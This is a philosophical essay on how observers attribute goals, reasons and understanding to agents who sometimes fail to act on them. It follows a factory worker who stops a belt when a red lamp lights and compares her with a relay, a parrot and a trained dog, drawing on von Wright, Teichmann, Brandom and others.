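# Attributing goals and reasons to agents that do not always act on them

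## The observer's problem

People make sense of one another by attributing goals and reasons. "He is saving for a house" attributes a goal, and "she left early because of the snow" attributes a reason. This report uses *attribution* for any claim an observer makes about an agent's goals, beliefs, understanding or reasons. Esterhazy writes in *Reasons for Action* (2013) that reasons "explain, predict and justify our conduct", and people usually attribute them without deliberating.

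Agents do not always act on the goals and reasons that observers attribute to them. A man who wants to lose weight orders the cake, and a driver who knows what a red light means goes through one. In each case the observer may have been wrong, or the observer may have been right and something kept the person from acting as expected. It is often hard to tell which, and it is not obvious what would settle the question. The problem belongs mainly to the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something for a reason, but it also draws heavily on the philosophy of dispositions, which covers the tendencies of glass and salt as well as those of people.

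A *goal* is an outcome at which an agent's actions aim. A *reason* for action is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. The two are connected. On the view of the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which Esterhazy sets out, anyone who acts for a reason wants something and believes that the action will help to get it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1984), in *Of Human Freedom*, gives the plain case of someone who opens a window to get fresh air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) nevertheless keeps goals and reasons apart: becoming rich can be somebody's goal, but it is not a consideration in the light of which she acts. The consideration would be something like the fact that this job pays well. So a goal, together with beliefs about how to reach it, gives an agent reasons. (Philosophers also dispute whether a reason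 is a state of mind or a fact in the world. Ordinary speech usually cites the fact, "because it is raining", and the examples below do the same.)

### The worker and the lamp

Suppose a factory teaches a worker to stop a conveyor belt when a red lamp lights. The lamp is a *signal*, something presented to an agent that calls for a particular response. Orders, questions and red traffic lights are also signals. Von Wright calls signals "challenges" and holds that a challenge becomes a reason only for an agent who is aware of it and understands it.

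A foreman watches the next 100 times the lamp lights and records whether the worker stops the belt. She stops it 94 times. Four of the six failures have an explanation: twice something blocked her view of the lamp, once the switch had no power, and once a colleague needed the belt to run. The other two have no explanation. The foreman checks the sight lines, the switch and the people nearby and finds nothing, and when he asks the worker, she can't explain them either.

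A relay, which is an electrically operated switch, could do the same job as her if it were wired to cut the power to the belt when the lamp lights, but nobody supposes that a relay understands anything.

### Three claims about a reason

An observer who says "She had a reason to stop" may mean that there was a reason for her to stop, that she had that reason, or that she acted on it. Much confusion about failures comes from switching between these meanings.

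Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, separates the claims with an example about a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie and Freddie like to dance and Bradley doesn't, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie and Freddie to go, but not for Bradley. Only Freddie knows about the dancing, so he has the reason in a sense in which Ronnie does not. Schroeder notes that we can therefore expect Freddie to go unless something else intervenes, and can criticise him if nothing does and he stays at home. We can do neither with Ronnie. If Freddie does go, the dancing can be the reason for which he went, though he might go for some other reason.

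Von Wright has a term for each of the last two claims. An *existing reason* is a consideration that the agent is aware of and understands as counting for or against an action, whether or not she acts on it. An *efficacious reason* is one on which she actually acted. The word "existing" can be slightly misleading, because it means existing for the agent. The dancing is not an existing reason for Ronnie, although it is a reason for him to go in the ordinary sense.

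Suppose the factory lamp lights while a stack of crates hides it from the worker. There is a reason for her to stop the belt, but she does not have that reason because she cannot see the lamp. When her colleague needs the belt to run, she sees the lamp and knows what it is for, so she has the reason to stop but acts on a different one. She may not have acted on the lamp in all 94 successes either. If the lunch bell rang just as the lamp lit on one of those occasions, she may have stopped the belt for lunch, and the foreman's tick would show only that she stopped it.

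Schroeder argues that an agent can have a reason to do something even when there is no reason for them to do it. He uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Bernie, at a cocktail party, holds a glass of gasoline that he believes is gin and tonic. There is an excellent reason for him to put it down, but he does not have that reason. He does have a reason to take a sip, by the same marks that applied to Freddie: we expect him to drink, we would find it odd if he did not, and if he drinks he does so for a reason. Yet no well-informed friend would list anything in favour of drinking it. Similarly, the factory worker might see low sun on the red glass, take the lamp to be lit and stop the belt. She would have acted sensibly and for a reason, although there was no reason to stop it. An observer who counts only the times the lamp is really lit will miss such cases, which are decent evidence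 of what she understands.

"Reason" has one more use that can mislead. The foreman might say, "The reason she didn't stop was the crates." The crates explain the failure, but she did not take them into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons lists such reasons separately, as ones that explain an action without favouring it or moving the agent. The colleague's need also explains why the belt ran on, but for her it was a reason to let it run.

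### Dispositions, defeaters and "normally"

Saying that the worker understands the lamp implies something about what she tends to do, beyond the lightings the foreman watched. A *disposition* is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, and the stock example is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) observes that nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. A fragile glass may sit in a cupboard for fifty years and never break. If it is wrapped in packing material, it may also survive a blow, and most people would still call it fragile.

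Mumford notes in *Dispositions* (1998) that many descriptions of minds have dispositional implications: to have a belief is, among other things, to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. It is a further question whether understanding a signal is nothing more than having the right disposition. The question is pressing in the case of the relay, which is disposed to cut the power when the lamp lights.

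An observer who attributes a goal or reason to an agent is claiming that the agent tends to act on it, but the evidence is a finite run of behaviour, some of which doesn't fit the claim. Two devices let observers keep the claim despite these failures.

A *defeater* is a circumstance that explains a failure to respond without counting against the attribution. The dead switch is a defeater, since nobody would conclude from it that the worker had forgotten what the lamp means. The word comes from a family of terms that Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, traces to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart's "Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" contains perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility, the feature of a claim that holds unless certain circumstances upset it. Usage varies, but here a defeater upsets the inference from "she did not stop"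 to "she does not understand", and leaves "she understands the lamp" standing. An *unexplained failure* is one for which neither the agent nor the observer can find a defeater, although there may have been one.

The other device is the *normally clause*, the qualification "normally" or "other things being equal" in a claim such as "she normally stops when the lamp lights". Such clauses rarely come with a full list of what they exclude. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* gives the example that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown special gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". Readers understand well enough that the clause also covers similar exceptions, although nobody has told them what counts as similar.

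Attributions of goals need the same clause. According to *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007), a person who wants a result and believes that an action is the most efficient way to get it will attempt that action, unless she thinks it has consequences she hates far more than she likes the result, believes she is incapable of it, gets distracted, or has a sudden brain haemorrhage. No one can say precisely where the list of exceptions ends. If the worker wants to keep her job and thinks that stopping the belt is the way to keep it, she will normally stop the belt, but not always, so the foreman still has the six failures to explain.

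The obvious weakness is that the list is open-ended. If every failure can be added to it, "she normally stops" cannot be refuted, and the foreman learns nothing from it. Many philosophers have raised this objection to scientific laws hedged in the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* treats it as a major challenge to any theory of such laws.

### What the foreman would like to know

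His record raises three questions. One is whether she understands the lamp as a reason to stop. If he looks only at the stops, she and the relay may look much alike. Her being a person does not settle the question, because people can have bare tendencies too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons adapts an example of Warren Quinn's in which someone turns on a radio because of a brute disposition to do so, seeing nothing to be said for it. That person does not seem to be acting for a reason. A perfect score would also have helped less than one might expect. Von Wright remarks that if someone does a thing at every opportunity, and for no particular reason, we may start to think of it as more like a reflex than an action.

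"She normally stops" might be a report of frequency, in which case 94 times out of 100 is surely enough. But imagine a second worker, at a belt with terrible wiring, who presses the switch every time the light comes on and finds it dead on 60 occasions out of 100. She stops the belt 40 times, and the wiring explains every failure. Some observers would say that she normally stops it and has had bad luck with the switch; others would say that she normally fails. Von Wright writes that an agent who is able to do something succeeds "normally or on most occasions" when he sets himself to do it. The second worker may well succeed normally even though she does not succeed on most occasions.

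Defeaters that nobody has found might have caused the two unexplained failures. Or she might understand the lamp less well than the foreman thought, or her understanding might somehow have been absent on those two occasions. The failures might also show very little, if occasional lapses are a normal part of acting for reasons.

Prediction depends on the answers. Suppose the foreman wants to know what will happen at the next lighting if the worker has a clear view, the switch works and nobody needs the belt. Excluding the four explained failures, she stopped 94 times out of 96, or about 98 per cent (assuming that none of the 94 stops took place under similar difficulties). To prevent failures like those four, he can clear her line of sight, mend the switch, and ask the colleague to say beforehand when the belt has to run. He knows of no cause to fix for the two unexplained failures, so he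 can only estimate how often such failures happen. Von Wright allows that an observer's predictions about someone's character can support the observer's view if they hold in many cases, even if they fail in some. He doesn't say how many failures are too many, and it is hard to see how one would set a limit.

Whether the foreman can leave the worker alone at a belt with no relay to back her up depends not only on her success rate but also on what produced her 94 successes. If the factory replaces the lamp with a bell tomorrow, he will expect a worker who understands to need one sentence of explanation, whereas an electrician will have to rewire the relay. A worker who has only a trained twitch at red lights might need to be taught again from scratch, though her record so far could be the same as that of the worker who understands.

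Von Wright thinks we explain actions by reasons mostly to judge whether the agent deserves blame or praise, which may depend crucially on the reasons she had. Missing a lamp behind a stack of crates is usually no fault, but he adds that we sometimes blame people for their ignorance too, as when someone ought to have known what the hooting of a horn meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons describes a person who runs into a burning house to help a trapped child, but only because he expects a reward. He does the right thing but deserves little credit for it. After the two unexplained failures, the foreman has to decide whether to reprimand the worker, retrain her or let the matter drop. A reprimand makes sense if she saw the lamp, knew what it meant and ignored it, and retraining makes sense if she never quite grasped what it was for. His record fits either explanation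 because it has only "belt ran on" in both rows.

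## What it takes to understand a signal as a reason

To find out whether the worker understands the lamp, the foreman could look beyond his record, for example at how she explains herself or what she does when a colleague ignores the lamp. Which of these matter depends on what it means to understand a signal.

Suppose a visitor is standing beside the belt when the lamp lights. He sees the lamp as clearly as the worker does, but it gives him no reason to do anything because he does not understand the signal. For von Wright, understanding a signal means knowing how to react to it adequately, and whether the agent then reacts is another question. If he is right, a foreman who sees the belt keep running while the lamp is lit cannot conclude from that alone that the worker does not understand the signal.

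Knowing how to react to a signal requires a good deal of background. Von Wright's fullest example is an order. The hearer has to know the language, hear the words, and know that an order is a reason for action that one person gives another. Someone who knew every word in "Stop the belt" but had never met the practice of giving orders might take it for the title of a song. The hearer must have learned both the language and the practice before the order comes, whereas a relay only has to have been wired by an electrician. So anyone who attributes a reason to the hearer will normally also attribute to her abilities, beliefs, desires and some grasp of the institutions she lives with.

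The worker's movements have physical causes, just as the relay's do. Von Wright thinks that growing up and learning "programme" a person's nervous system, so that the sound of an order sets off changes in the brain that move the muscles. He insists only that talk of a brain "understanding" messages is a metaphor. The person understands the order, and the brain is in a state that makes this possible. A programmed brain need not react the same way every time, because it responds to many stimuli together. Von Wright matches this to the fact that a person may have reasons against an action as well as for it.

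Ability matters too. In *Norms and Existence*, an earlier chapter of von Wright's, an officer orders a soldier to swim across a river, and the soldier says he can't swim. If that is true, he cannot have disobeyed, because disobedience is possible only where obedience is. On this account, someone disobeys an order if he understands it, is able to do that kind of thing, and doesn't try. If he tries and an obstacle stops him, he has failed without disobeying, although von Wright sees no sharp border between failing and disobeying in particular cases. A new employee who has never learnt to work the stop switch therefore can't ignore the lamp, whereas the worker with a dead switch still has the general ability to stop belts and lacks only the chance to use it that day.

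### Criteria and symptoms

To establish whether the worker understands the lamp, the foreman can begin by asking her. Von Wright gives weight to what people say they understand, believe and want, but he does not treat it as final, since an agent's past and later behaviour may override it. If the worker says she had no idea what the lamp was for, but the foreman knows she trained two newcomers to use it last month, he will not believe her.

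None of this behaviour entails that she understands the lamp. But von Wright denies that it is merely a sign of something else that an observer could in principle establish with certainty. He calls such behaviour a *criterion*, which is evidence for an attribution because of what the attribution means. Part of what people mean by "she understands the lamp" is that she does and says this sort of thing. A *symptom*, by contrast, is evidence because people have found by experience that it goes with what they are attributing. The distinction comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose interpreters disagree about what he meant by it. Von Wright doesn't try to settle that disagreement.

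Von Wright imagines that physiologists find a neural pattern that accompanies a simple reason for a simple action, such as being thirsty and drinking. To find the pattern and test it on further cases, they must first establish by other means who is thirsty. Similarly, to develop a scan that detects an understanding of the lamp, researchers would first have to sort workers into those who understand it and those who don't, by watching them and talking to them. If the scan then came out negative for a worker who stops the belt, explains why and corrects others, the researchers would have grounds to doubt the scan. Von Wright allows that a correlation might become so well confirmed that people would be extremely reluctant to give it up. The neural state could then conceivably serve as a criterion, but only as one among many.

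On this view, a better instrument would not reveal understanding hidden behind the worker's behaviour. Von Wright says that the existence of a reason cannot be located in a state or process at a particular time and place. He calls it a "global" fact about a person. That fits how people judge, since nobody decides from one stop or one failure whether a colleague understands a warning light. A drawback is that if criteria never entail what they are criteria of, two careful observers may have all the evidence there is and still disagree about a borderline case, with no further fact to decide between them.

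### Being able to leave the belt running

A working relay cuts the power every time the lamp lights, but on von Wright's view this does not make it a better candidate for understanding the lamp than a worker who misses six lightings in a hundred. Normally, an agent who is able to do something does it on some occasions and omits it on others. Von Wright likens actions that an agent has learnt but cannot abstain from, as in kleptomania, to reflexes.

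He accepts that someone with a perfect record can be acting for a reason. People who do something at every opportunity usually have a reason, such as enjoying it enormously or being obliged to do it. A worker who stopped the belt 100 times out of 100 because it was her job would have acted for a reason each time, provided she could have let it run. The foreman has seen the actual worker let it run once, when her colleague needed the belt.

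Even the requirement that the agent "could have" acted otherwise is weaker than it seems. Von Wright discusses someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint and says that he could not refuse. Von Wright holds that even if the man really couldn't, handing it over was surely an action of his if he knew how to do it or had learnt its significance, though there is some temptation to call it a reflex. So a worker who is terrified of the foreman and feels she has no choice may still be stopping the belt for a reason.

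Some failures to respond to a signal are part of acting for reasons, but not every failure is evidence of an ability to do otherwise. When the worker lets the belt run for her colleague, she shows that the lamp doesn't simply drive her hand to the switch. Her two unexplained failures don't obviously show this, because a reflex can also fail to occur, and a relay with a loose contact can fail to click.

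### Learning what "you have to" means

Von Wright says that the agent must know how to react, but he does not explain how an observer can tell that a beginner has learned this. Teichmann (2020), in *Meaning, Understanding and Action*, approaches understanding through teaching and learning, building on the work of the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

Anscombe was trying to say what a promise is. If you promise to do something, you then have to do it, but every attempt to define this "have to" seems circular or misses the point. If it means that you will upset someone otherwise, that misses the point, because the other person may never find out that you broke the promise. Saying that you have to do it if you want to obey the rule of promising is circular, because the rule is that if you promise to do something, you have to do it. So Anscombe looked instead at how people use such words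 and how children learn them.

Anscombe was interested in what she called *stopping modals* and *forcing modals*, expressions such as "you can't" and "you have to". They resemble commands, but a command such as "Move your king" can stand alone, while "You have to move your king" goes with another statement that gives the reason, such as "Your king is in check". Anscombe called this second statement a *logos*. In the cases that interested her most, a learner has to pick up both statements together, because neither makes sense without the other. Teichmann points out that this isn't always so. In a party game, everyone dances until the music stops, and then everyone has to find a chair. The players understood "The music has stopped" before they heard of the game, and the rule makes it a logos for "You have to find a chair". Similarly, anybody can see that the factory lamp is lit, and the factory's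 rule makes "The lamp is lit" a logos for "You have to stop the belt".

According to Teichmann, a child who understands "you have to" must be able to ask "Why?" and answer it with a suitable logos, and she must do what she has to do often enough. He admits that "often enough" is vague, but thinks it no vaguer than many things people say about skills. For example, a child can play the piano when she gets things sufficiently right sufficiently often, and she understands "plus" when she uses it correctly often enough. But a good speller can misspell a word on purpose and still be a good speller, because spelling is something she can do if she wants to. Teaching a child "you have to" aims at an inclination as well as an ability, so that she regularly becomes willing to do something once she understands that she has to do it.

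This is mostly compatible with von Wright's view that, once an agent understands, whether she reacts is "another question". Von Wright is speaking of a single occasion, on which a child may know well that she has to put her shoes on and still leave them where they are. Teichmann is speaking of a run of occasions, and if the child has never done what she "has to" do, it is hard to see what would make it true that she has learnt the phrase.

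Compliance can't be the only test of understanding, though, even for a beginner. Small children sometimes break a rule all day and still report their brothers for breaking it. Teichmann allows that a child who complies too rarely may lack either understanding or will, and that we need other evidence to tell which. His strict requirement therefore applies only to the child who never complies.

How much evidence we need that a learner understands also depends on what she is learning. The factory worker learnt "you have to" decades ago, so when the factory hires her she needs to learn only one new logos, which someone can tell her in a sentence. The foreman can credit her with understanding without waiting for a long run of stops. A parent would have to wait for one with a child who is still learning what it is to have to do anything.

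### Why adults get the benefit of the doubt

Teichmann doubts that normal adults keep most promises and follow most rules, though they certainly understand "you have to". This counts against the idea that understanding shows itself in compliance. Adults also cheat at poker while knowing the rules perfectly well. He explains that we presume people above a certain age and of normal intelligence understand the words they use and hear, unless something special shows otherwise. If an adult promises to drive you to the airport, fails to turn up and then protests that he didn't know what promises were, you may dismiss the protest without proving that he understood, unless he can point to something extraordinary.

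Teichmann lists everyday criteria for whether people knew they were meant to do something. They show that they knew if they admit it when caught, can answer "What were you meant to do?", have readily followed the rule elsewhere, or complain when others break it. Being a learner, being sincerely surprised at a rebuke, or having had a stroke that damaged the memory counts against their having known. Teichmann also describes things like the stroke as defeating circumstances, but unlike the dead switch, a stroke with memory loss might explain the worker's failure by showing that she no longer understands the lamp.

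Teichmann denies that the presumption is a generalisation from experience. On his view, we do not infer that an adult probably understands their words from the fact that most adults have turned out to. The evidence for such a generalisation would have to come largely from past conversations, and in those conversations people already took one another to understand, without first checking that they did.

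Teichmann compares the presumption of understanding with Anscombe's example of a grocer. A customer orders potatoes and the grocer delivers a sack, so the customer owes him £10. The customer might not owe the money if half the potatoes were rotten, if the grocer left the sack two miles from the house, or if the two of them were acting in a film. No one can list all such circumstances in advance. But the grocer doesn't have to rule them out before he sends the bill, and he is not judging the debt probable because past deliveries usually produced one. People could not buy and sell on credit if they did not let the conclusion stand in the absence of special circumstances. Teichmann argues that they could not talk to one another without a similar presumption of understanding.

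The argument seems right about conversation in general, since anyone testing it would have to ask questions and trust the answers. It is less clear whether it extends to a signal such as a red lamp beside a conveyor belt. The presumption covers the words of a shared language, but the lamp is a local convention that most adults have never heard of, so the foreman has to check that somebody has explained it to a new employee. Once somebody has, and she has shown that she followed, it becomes reasonable to extend the presumption to the lamp. This rests partly on her being a competent adult, and that part of the ground is not inductive. Whether the factory's training usually works is an empirical question, and the foreman may well keep statistics on it.

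One adult can ignore a rule and still understand it, but if nearly everyone ignores it, the rule starts to lose its meaning. Teichmann suggests that this may have happened to various forms of etiquette. If every worker in the factory let the belts run under lit lamps for years, "The lamp is lit, so you have to stop" would become an empty phrase, and it would be unclear what a newcomer was supposed to understand by it. So even after childhood, the group still has to follow the rule "often enough" for it to keep its meaning. Von Wright makes a similar-sounding claim in *Norms and Existence*, that disobedience to an order must be the exception if the threat of punishment behind it is to be effective. But his claim is about whether people fear the punishment, and they can understand an order without fearing it.

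### A parrot that calls out "red"

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that understanding differs from mere responding because it involves reasoning. *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories* (Brandom, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and are not giving an empirical description of it.

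Robert Brandom, who has done much to develop Sellars's ideas, explains the point with a parrot in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*. A trainer could teach the bird to make the noise "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a human observer would say it. Brandom says the parrot and the human would then share a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning that both dependably respond in one way to one kind of thing and differently to others. Such dispositions are very common, and even a lump of iron has one, because it rusts in some environments and not in others. Observation requires such dispositions, but they aren't enough for understanding.

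The parrot does not understand what follows from its noise or what would be a reason for it. The human speaker takes "That's red" to imply that the thing has a colour and to rule out its being green, and accepts "It's scarlet" as a reason for saying so. A speaker who says "That's red" commits herself to a claim that she can use as a premise and that others may ask her to back up. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, defines the kind of content that claims have as content that can both serve as a reason and need one. Brandom groups the thermostat with the parrot. Their responses can mean something to us, as a reading on an instrument does, but mean nothing to the parrot or the thermostat.

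The argument is about reports, but it carries over fairly easily to stopping a belt. The worker uses "The lamp is lit" as a premise from which she concludes that the belt has to stop and perhaps that there is a jam further down the line, and she would take a faulty bulb as a reason to withdraw that premise. The relay responds to the lamp circuit without drawing any conclusions. Brandom adds that no language could consist only of direct reports, because a report counts as one only through its links to other claims. If that is right, nobody could understand the lamp and nothing else. Von Wright reached much the same conclusion by a different route when he said that an order presupposes a whole background of learning. Neither says how many conclusions a person must be able to draw, and there is probably no definite number.

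### Testing the worker and the relay

These accounts suggest several things for the foreman to try. He can ask the worker why she stopped the belt, and she will say that the lamp was lit. An engineer might fit the relay with a loudspeaker that plays "because the lamp was lit" each time it cuts the power, but the relay would then be no different from the parrot, and a second question would show it. If the foreman asks why the lamp matters, or what should happen if it lights while the belt is already standing still, the worker will find something to say, even if it isn't very good, while the loudspeaker will play the same sentence. A fluent answer is not conclusive, though, because a worker might recite the safety leaflet perfectly and never look at the lamp.

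Suppose the next belt keeps running while its own lamp is lit. The worker shouts to the man in charge of it and is annoyed when he shrugs. Teichmann thinks such behaviour is often noteworthy, and here it gives the foreman evidence, which her own stops couldn't, that she understands the lamp as a reason to stop. A mere reflex to red lights would give her no grounds to complain about anybody else's belt. The test works even for a worker who often fails to stop her own belt, since people who break a rule may still resent it when others do.

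The foreman could also make the switch from lamp to bell. One sentence should be enough for a worker who understands, because she already knows what the lamp was for. A relay would have to be rewired, which isn't a way of telling it anything. A few mistakes in the first week would be weak evidence that the worker doesn't understand, since someone can fully understand the new signal and still look for the old one out of habit.

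The worker treated the colleague's need for the belt as a reason against stopping it. An engineer could give the relay an override button, and its behaviour would then vary with the colleague's needs too, but only in the one way the engineer had foreseen. The worker can take account of something no one listed, for instance that stopping the belt at this moment would tip a load onto somebody's foot. She may weigh such things badly, but she would still differ from the relay, which has nothing to weigh, though the contrast would become less sharp with every exception the engineer built in.

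An engineer who knew about any one of these tests in advance could probably build a relay that passed it. Passing them all is harder because the results have to be consistent with one another. If the worker says on Monday that the lamp protects people's hands, the foreman can expect her to stop the belt on Tuesday when she sees a hand in danger, even though the lamp is dark. The foreman is looking for what von Wright calls a global fact about a person, in this case a pattern across what she says, does and expects of others. Her 94 stops are a fairly small part of that pattern.

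### A worker who does not care

The accounts so far leave out what the worker wants. Many philosophers hold that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would somehow help to satisfy her desires, a view called *internalism* about reasons. Teichmann cites Bernard Williams, among others, for this view. In Schroeder's party example, too, the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go because he likes to dance.

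Suppose that nobody is in danger, and that the worker has handed in her notice and no longer cares what happens to the factory's goods. She sees the lamp light, but stopping the belt would serve none of her desires. An internalist will say that she has no reason to stop it. If that is right, the foreman was wrong to think that any agent who notices the lamp and understands it thereby has a reason to stop the belt, and the worker has not failed to respond to a reason when she lets it run.

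Teichmann answers with a game of chess. Your opponent says, "You have to move your king, it's in check." An internalist who thinks this gives you a reason only if you want to play by the rules must explain what the words mean. The internalist may say that they merely state the fact that any other move would not count as a chess move. But scratching your head isn't a chess move either, and it breaks no rule, so this leaves out the difference between breaking a rule and doing something else. The explanation also relies on "the rules of chess", which include the rule it was meant to explain, that you have to get your king out of check. Alternatively, the internalist may say that "you have to" is only a command. But this loses the link with a logos, even though "My king was in check" is what a player says when asked why he moved it.

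Teichmann says that lacking a desire does not in general count as a special circumstance, as the sack of potatoes being two miles from the house does. The practice determines which circumstances count, and a player who says "Ah no; you see, I don't want to move my king" has not mentioned one of them. Teichmann grants that it is often a truism that someone will do a thing only if she wants to. It doesn't follow that she has reason to do only what she wants, because people can want unreasonable things.

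Teichmann's most ambitious argument is about language. An internalist who says "I have no reason to do it unless I want to" is using the word "want" according to the rules of English. On her own view, she has no reason to follow those rules unless she wants to. But she cannot formulate that desire without using "want", or some equivalent, according to a rule. Teichmann concludes that people must already follow some rules before they can want to follow one, so wanting to cannot be what gives them their reason to follow rules.

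That reply may work for language, because no one can opt out of language while arguing about it. It is less persuasive for the lamp, because people can and do leave factories. Teichmann allows that a reflective adult may find reason to reject an entire practice, so his reply supports a narrower claim about the worker. As long as she is working under the rule, "I didn't feel like it" is not equivalent to "the switch was dead", and the foreman need not accept it as an excuse. An internalist could agree with that and still deny that she had a reason.

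The foreman can learn what he wanted to know without settling this dispute. The indifferent worker can say what she was meant to do and could teach a newcomer to do it, so she understands what the lamp calls for, whether or not it gives her a reason. But to infer that she will probably stop the belt, the foreman also needs some view about what she cares about.

### Animals

If understanding a signal involves giving reasons and answering "Why?", creatures without language seem unable to do it. Von Wright accepts this. He thinks that animals aim at things, make choices and may even be torn between alternatives, but that they do not act for reasons. In his view, having reasons requires a capacity for self-reflection, and he connects its absence in animals with their limited language. Any explanation of their behaviour, he says, must cite inner and outer stimuli. He thinks a human being is, if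 anything, "more" of a machine than an animal, with more complex machinery, but that we can also understand human beings as persons.

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock disagrees. Niederl (2021) sets out Glock's argument in *Practical Animal Reasoning*. Animals pursue goals and are guided by their representations of their surroundings, so they act on pairs of beliefs and desires. To act on such pairs is to act intentionally, which implies acting for reasons. Since Glock takes reasons to be facts, an animal that acts in the light of the facts acts in the light of reasons. Von Wright grants that we can attribute aims and intentions to animals, though he is less sure that they "have" them, but he does not extend this to reasons.

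It is not clear that he is entitled to. He recognises two main sources of reasons. One is a signal, and the other is a want combined with an opinion about how to satisfy it, as in his example of the open window. The second doesn't seem to require self-reflection. In his discussion of the brain, his example of a simple reason is thirst as a reason for drinking, although elsewhere he calls thirst a motive of an "animal character". If thirst can give a person a reason to drink, he needs to explain why it can't give a horse one.

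In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley takes a position in between, arguing that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons tied to a particular context. Her *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) sets two conditions for such reasons to be the animal's own: holism (roughly, that its behaviour depends on several of its states together) and the possibility of mistake. She does not require inferential promiscuity, the ability to combine any belief with any other in reasoning. She therefore disagrees with Brandom, who holds that understanding depends on a web of inferences.

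Suppose the factory trains a dog to press a pedal that stops the belt when the lamp lights, and rewards it with a biscuit. The dog will go around a stack of crates to reach the pedal, but may not press it after a large dinner. If low sun on the lamp's glass makes the dog go to the pedal, and it then looks again and walks away, we would naturally say it made a mistake. A relay with damp contacts may also cut the power when the lamp is dark, but it has only malfunctioned, because nothing else about it gives us a basis for saying that it took the lamp to be lit. By Hurley's conditions, the dog plausibly has a reason to press the pedal, even if it can't use the fact that the lamp is lit for anything else.

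Other philosophers doubt that a yes-or-no verdict is much help here. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley that the choice between an intentional agent and a mere stimulus-response machine is a false one, but he questions whether everyday talk of beliefs and desires is the right way to map what lies between. Keil collects the qualifications that writers on animal minds rely on, such as "only in an attenuated sense" and "at least rudimentary kinds of". Given such qualifications, two people who both say that a dog has reasons may not agree on very much. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that animals are likely to be self-conscious if they reason about means and ends in ways that involve individual innovation. Von Wright based his denial on a lack of self-reflection, so if Hegarty is right, evidence that an animal had worked out a new means for itself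 would count directly against that denial.

The case against von Wright is strong for reasons that come from wants but weaker for signals. The dog responds to the lamp because it expects a biscuit, and if the biscuits stop, it will in time stop pressing the pedal without breaking any rule it knew of. If the factory cancels the worker's bonus, she may stop responding to the lamp too, but she will still know that she is meant to stop the belt, and she can be ashamed of letting it run, or defiant about it. When the foreman says that the dog "knows it has to stop the belt", he is probably claiming more than he has evidence for, though "it wants the biscuit and expects the pedal to bring it" may be true.

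## Which reason the agent acted on

The lamp gives the worker a reason to stop the belt, but even if she understands the lamp perfectly, she may stop for another reason, such as wanting her lunch or wanting to impress someone. Von Wright distinguishes between the reasons an agent has, which he calls existing reasons, and the reasons she acts on, which he calls efficacious. This distinction doesn't explain what makes a reason efficacious, and philosophers still disagree about that.

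### An engagement and a promise

Von Wright imagines someone who declines an invitation to a party, saying that he has another engagement. He does have one, and it is a good excuse. But he is also shy, expects to be bored, and is afraid of running into a man he intensely dislikes. If the engagement had nothing to do with his declining, the reason still existed and still excuses him, but it doesn't explain why he stayed away.

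It is uncertain even which reasons he had. Perhaps it never occurred to him that the other man might be there, in which case his fear was not among his reasons. But he knew that the man was a great friend of the hosts and often visited them, so one could say that he must have known "subconsciously" that the man might be there. Von Wright asks who could tell which is true.

In another of von Wright's cases, a man keeps a promise to do something shady, perhaps criminal, and can expect a favour in return. When someone asks why he did it, he says that a promise is a promise. The reasons affect one another, because the shadiness of the deed makes the promise a weaker reason for doing it but may also make the favour more likely, since the other person will be greatly obliged to him. When one reason would have been enough without the rest, von Wright calls the action over-determined. So the answer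 to "Which reason did he act on?" may not be a single reason.

### Agreement instead of a hidden fact

Von Wright holds that to explain an action by a reason is to connect the two in one's understanding, and that the efficacious reasons are those in whose light we understand the action. He denies that any further fact makes the connection true, so there is nothing in the man that settled which reason moved him and that he or an observer might later discover. He expects readers to find this shocking, and he raises the obvious objection that it seems to let anyone explain anyone's actions however they like.

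His answer starts from ordinary cases. An agent can usually say why she did something, and nobody has grounds for doubting her. The "truth" of her explanation consists in the agreement between her and her observers. When agent and observer disagree, as they might about the promise, the observer can appeal to the man's history. Perhaps he has only ever kept promises when he stood to gain. The observer can also predict that the man will break his next promise unless keeping it benefits him. If such predictions mostly come true, they support the selfish explanation. The observer may then show the man this evidence, and he may come to accept the explanation, so that they agree again.

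Von Wright thinks it is misleading to say that the man has finally seen the truth about himself. The man supposedly failed to see the connection between his deed and the selfish reason. But to make that connection is to understand the deed as done for that reason, and he had not yet understood it that way. Von Wright concludes that "under the veil there was in fact nothing to be seen".

On von Wright's account, the man must already have expected a favour when he acted, so he can't just make up the reason afterwards. Perhaps the thought flashed through his mind and he pushed it aside out of conscience, which would make his first answer half sincere. The new explanation is better because it fits more of what people know about his life. Von Wright adds that in some cases the motives really are confused, and whoever explains the action gives them an order they didn't have before.

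Sometimes the man never comes to agree with observers about his motives. They may then disqualify him as a judge of his own case, for instance if they think he is too corrupt to explain his motives honestly and coherently, and decide the matter by agreeing among themselves. Von Wright finds this tragic. Lecturing in 1984, he warned against authorities who overrule people about their own motives in the name of a higher truth. He also admitted that the line between rational argument and brainwashing is not always sharp.

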